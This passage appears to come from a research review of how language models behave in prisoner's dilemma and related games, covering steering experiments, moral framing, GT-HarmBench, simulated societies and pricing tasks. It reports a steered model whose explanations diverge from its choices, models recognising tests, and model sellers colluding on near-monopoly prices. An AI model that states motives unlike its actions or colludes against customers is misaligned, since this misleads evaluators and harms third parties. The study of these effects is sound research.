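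Chojnacki gave Llama-3-8B each of the 64 possible histories of a three-round game and measured the probabilities that its fourth move would be "green" (cooperate) or "blue" (defect). One of the model's features responds to text about good and bad faith, such as "good-faith negotiation". The average probability of defection was 47% with this feature added and 75% with it subtracted, and the paper reports this difference as a 28-point reduction. Without steering, the average was about 70%, so adding the feature lowered it by only about 23 points.

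Steering Gemma-2B with a "sacrifice" feature moved its defection rate between 22% and 69%. A "trust" feature moved it only between 47% and 50%, although trust seems central to the game.

A feature's name may therefore be a poor guide to why it changes the model's choices. The features for the words "green" and "blue" also had large effects, presumably only because they made one answer more likely. Subtracting an "environment" feature increased defection substantially, perhaps because "green" was the word for cooperation. Swapping the two colours would show which features affect cooperation and which affect only the choice of word.

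Chojnacki hopes that steering with the good-faith feature will work beyond the game. The experiment measured only the next word in one kind of prompt, and the search had picked features with large effects on that prompt. Steering that works well there could have less effect, or a different one, when an agent negotiates in full sentences.

### When words and choices come apart

Another problem is that when agents explain their choices, steering may change the explanation more than the choice. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. For altruism, they had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas twice, once with instructions to be selfless and once with instructions to look after itself. The altruism vector was the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets of answers.

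Adding this vector made the model more generous when it had $100 to share with a player who had no say in the split. It gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Subtracting the vector did not reliably make the model more selfish, and strong negative steering even raised its offers in two games. Selfishness may therefore not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model.

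The forgiveness vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving, as rated by another language model, GPT-4.1-mini. The ratings rose in every game, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a constructed history. But the model's choices became less forgiving in a trust game, a punishment game and a game about choosing partners.

In the trust game, the model could invest money with a partner who had earlier kept everything. Under strong steering, it sounded more forgiving than it did without steering and wrote about rebuilding confidence, but it sent less money, a cautious sum of around $30. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and point to the possible gains from investing.

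Anyone who judged this model by its explanations would have concluded that the steering had worked. Sun and Zhang could see the difference between its explanations and its choices only because the games required choices they could count. They tested one small model on single decisions, not on games played over many rounds. Even so, an evaluation of a steered agent should record its actions separately from its stated motives.

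### From neutral games to moral stories

Game scores would be more useful if they predicted how a model behaves when cooperation has a moral meaning. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the moral versions, a business partner could break a contract by misreporting earnings, a technology company could violate its users' privacy, or a manufacturer could choose a cheaper but more polluting process. A neutral version had no moral content. Opponents either always cooperated or always defected.

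All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions than in the neutral one, and the average rate rose from 17% to 41%. Rates in the moral versions ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o mini. The models' ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.91), so the neutral game predicted quite well which models would act more morally, but not how often they would do so. For example, GPT-4o and o3-mini both cooperated 20% of the time in the neutral version, but 68% and 47% of the time, respectively, in the moral versions.

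These rates count any defection as immoral, even against an opponent who always defects. A model playing Tit for Tat would therefore score only about 50%. Counting retaliation as immoral seems harsh in the contract story, where the other partner has already broken the agreement, but it makes more sense in the other two stories, where retaliating against a rival company would harm users or the environment.

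The models also cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early. Rewording the prompts changed the cooperation rates of the two models tested by about 2 percentage points on average, much less than the layout changes described in the previous section did.

### GT-HarmBench and high-risk decisions

The prediction works less well when more than the story changes. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn a public catalogue of AI risks into stories that fit six games, in each of which two players choose between two moves. The current version has 1,535 stories, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas; an earlier version had 2,009 stories. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival country makes the same choice. The model answers once from each side, with no later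 rounds.

Across 15 models and all six games, the two answers produced the best joint outcome 61% of the time. Both sides cooperated 47% of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast reached 2%.

Five of these models also appear in the earlier table of Affonso's results. The comparison below shows their overall cooperation rates from that table next to the percentage of prisoner's dilemma stories in which both sides cooperated.

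| Model | Affonso's games | High-risk stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 84 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 49 |

The two most cooperative models in the repeated games were the least cooperative in the stories. The lack of later rounds in the stories may explain much of the difference for the Gemini models, since Gemini 3 Pro also stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games. The GPT-5 models cooperated far more when a story gave them a reason to. The two measures aren't identical, and five models are too few for a general rule, but using scores from one setting to choose among these models for the other would have been misleading.

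Cobben and colleagues also removed the stories and showed the models only the payoffs. On average, 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas then ended in mutual defection. Most models behaved similarly without the stories but differed greatly with them. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect in the same direction, lowering the rate of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by about 11 percentage points. Describing a mediator in the prompt raised the rate of best joint outcomes across the six games, consistent with *CoopEval*'s results for mediators.

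These stories are closer to real decisions than a table of points, but the model still only states a choice, and it may act differently when it has to carry out a decision over many steps. The researchers found signs that models recognised the stories as tests in 0.34% of the reasoning they checked, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

### Groups that resemble people, made of agents that don't

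Researchers who use models to simulate societies face a similar problem, because the total can be realistic even when the individuals are not. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models. Each player had several neighbours and chose one move per round to play against all of them. In each pairing, a player earned 7 points for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting alone, and 0 for cooperating alone or for mutual defection. Because the last two payoffs are equal, this is a borderline prisoner's dilemma.

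The researchers tried nine open models and kept Llama 4, whose overall cooperation was closest to the human data. As in the human groups, cooperation among its copies fell early and then levelled off. But even this model cooperated less than people did. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time and the agents 29%. On a network where some players had many more neighbours than others, people cooperated 41% of the time and the agents 31%.

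On the grid, cooperation rates varied more among people than among agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points, respectively. Human groups contained both frequent cooperators and frequent defectors, while most agents cooperated at close to the average rate.

The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. After an agent cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from a person's in the same situation by an average of 39 percentage points. After defecting, agents responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who moved at random reduced the 39-point gap to 25 points, but the remaining agents still didn't follow the same rule as people.

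The agents got wrong how each person responds to others, and this matters most when a simulation is supposed to predict the effect of a change. For example, a city might want to know whether showing residents how many of their neighbours save water would lead them to save more. The answer depends on how each resident responds to the others. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore recommend checking individual behaviour as well as group totals before using models in place of people.

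### When cooperation means fixing prices

The main objection to the game as a test of good conduct is that cooperation can be harmful. Two rival shops cooperate in the game's sense when they both charge a high price, and defect when they undercut each other. Their four payoffs can match the game's standard values exactly, but they leave out the customers, who usually lose more from high prices than the shops gain.

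The qualities that Axelrod admired also make a cartel stable. Its members start with high prices, punish anyone who undercuts them, and forgive a rival who raises prices again. The training rewards described above also ignore harm to people outside the game. Between two sellers, the norm against defecting on a cooperator forbids undercutting a rival who has kept prices high. A reward for joint payoff favours the monopoly price, unless the designer also counts the customers' losses.

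The pricing experiment by Lu and colleagues gives some evidence about whether a model's cooperation in the game carries over in this way. Two copies of a model set prices as competing sellers. When the prompts encouraged collusion, all three versions of GPT-4o charged more than the competitive price. The original charged the most, close to a monopoly price, followed by the rational version and then the moral one. When the prompts emphasised competition, the original still charged slightly more than the competitive price, the rational version charged the competitive price, and the moral version charged well below it.

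The original GPT-4o fits the objection, since it cooperated almost always in the game and set the highest prices. The moral version cooperated nearly as often but set the lowest prices, so a high cooperation rate does not by itself mean that a model will collude. Its low prices are hard to explain by the preference it was supposed to learn, because a seller that sets its price as if its rival would charge the same should move towards the monopoly price. The model may have given some weight to customers' interests, or the training may have changed it in ways the researchers did not intend.

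The best reply to the objection is that the game measures a component of behaviour, such as returning cooperation or retaliating, but does not establish whether that component is good. A later test could give the same agent one task where cooperation helps everyone affected and a pricing task where it harms customers, and check whether the agent tells them apart. On this view, a high score in the game is a reason to run the pricing test as well.

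*Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, supports part of this reply. It proposes measuring separate properties of agents, including altruism, spite, trustworthiness and how easily others can exploit them, and studying how each one affects interactions between agents. It doesn't claim that any of these properties is always desirable, because whether a property is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where the agent is used.

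But the essay argues that more rounds of the prisoner's dilemma are unlikely to help. Its reasons include that the game is simple, that models know it from their training data, and that irrelevant wording affects how they play. It adds that a model may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, in which case its cooperation would give false reassurance about more capable agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation would keep simulated dilemmas mainly for checking predictions. For example, if separate tests show that an agent keeps its promises and is hard to exploit, researchers can predict how it will play and then check that prediction in a simulated dilemma.
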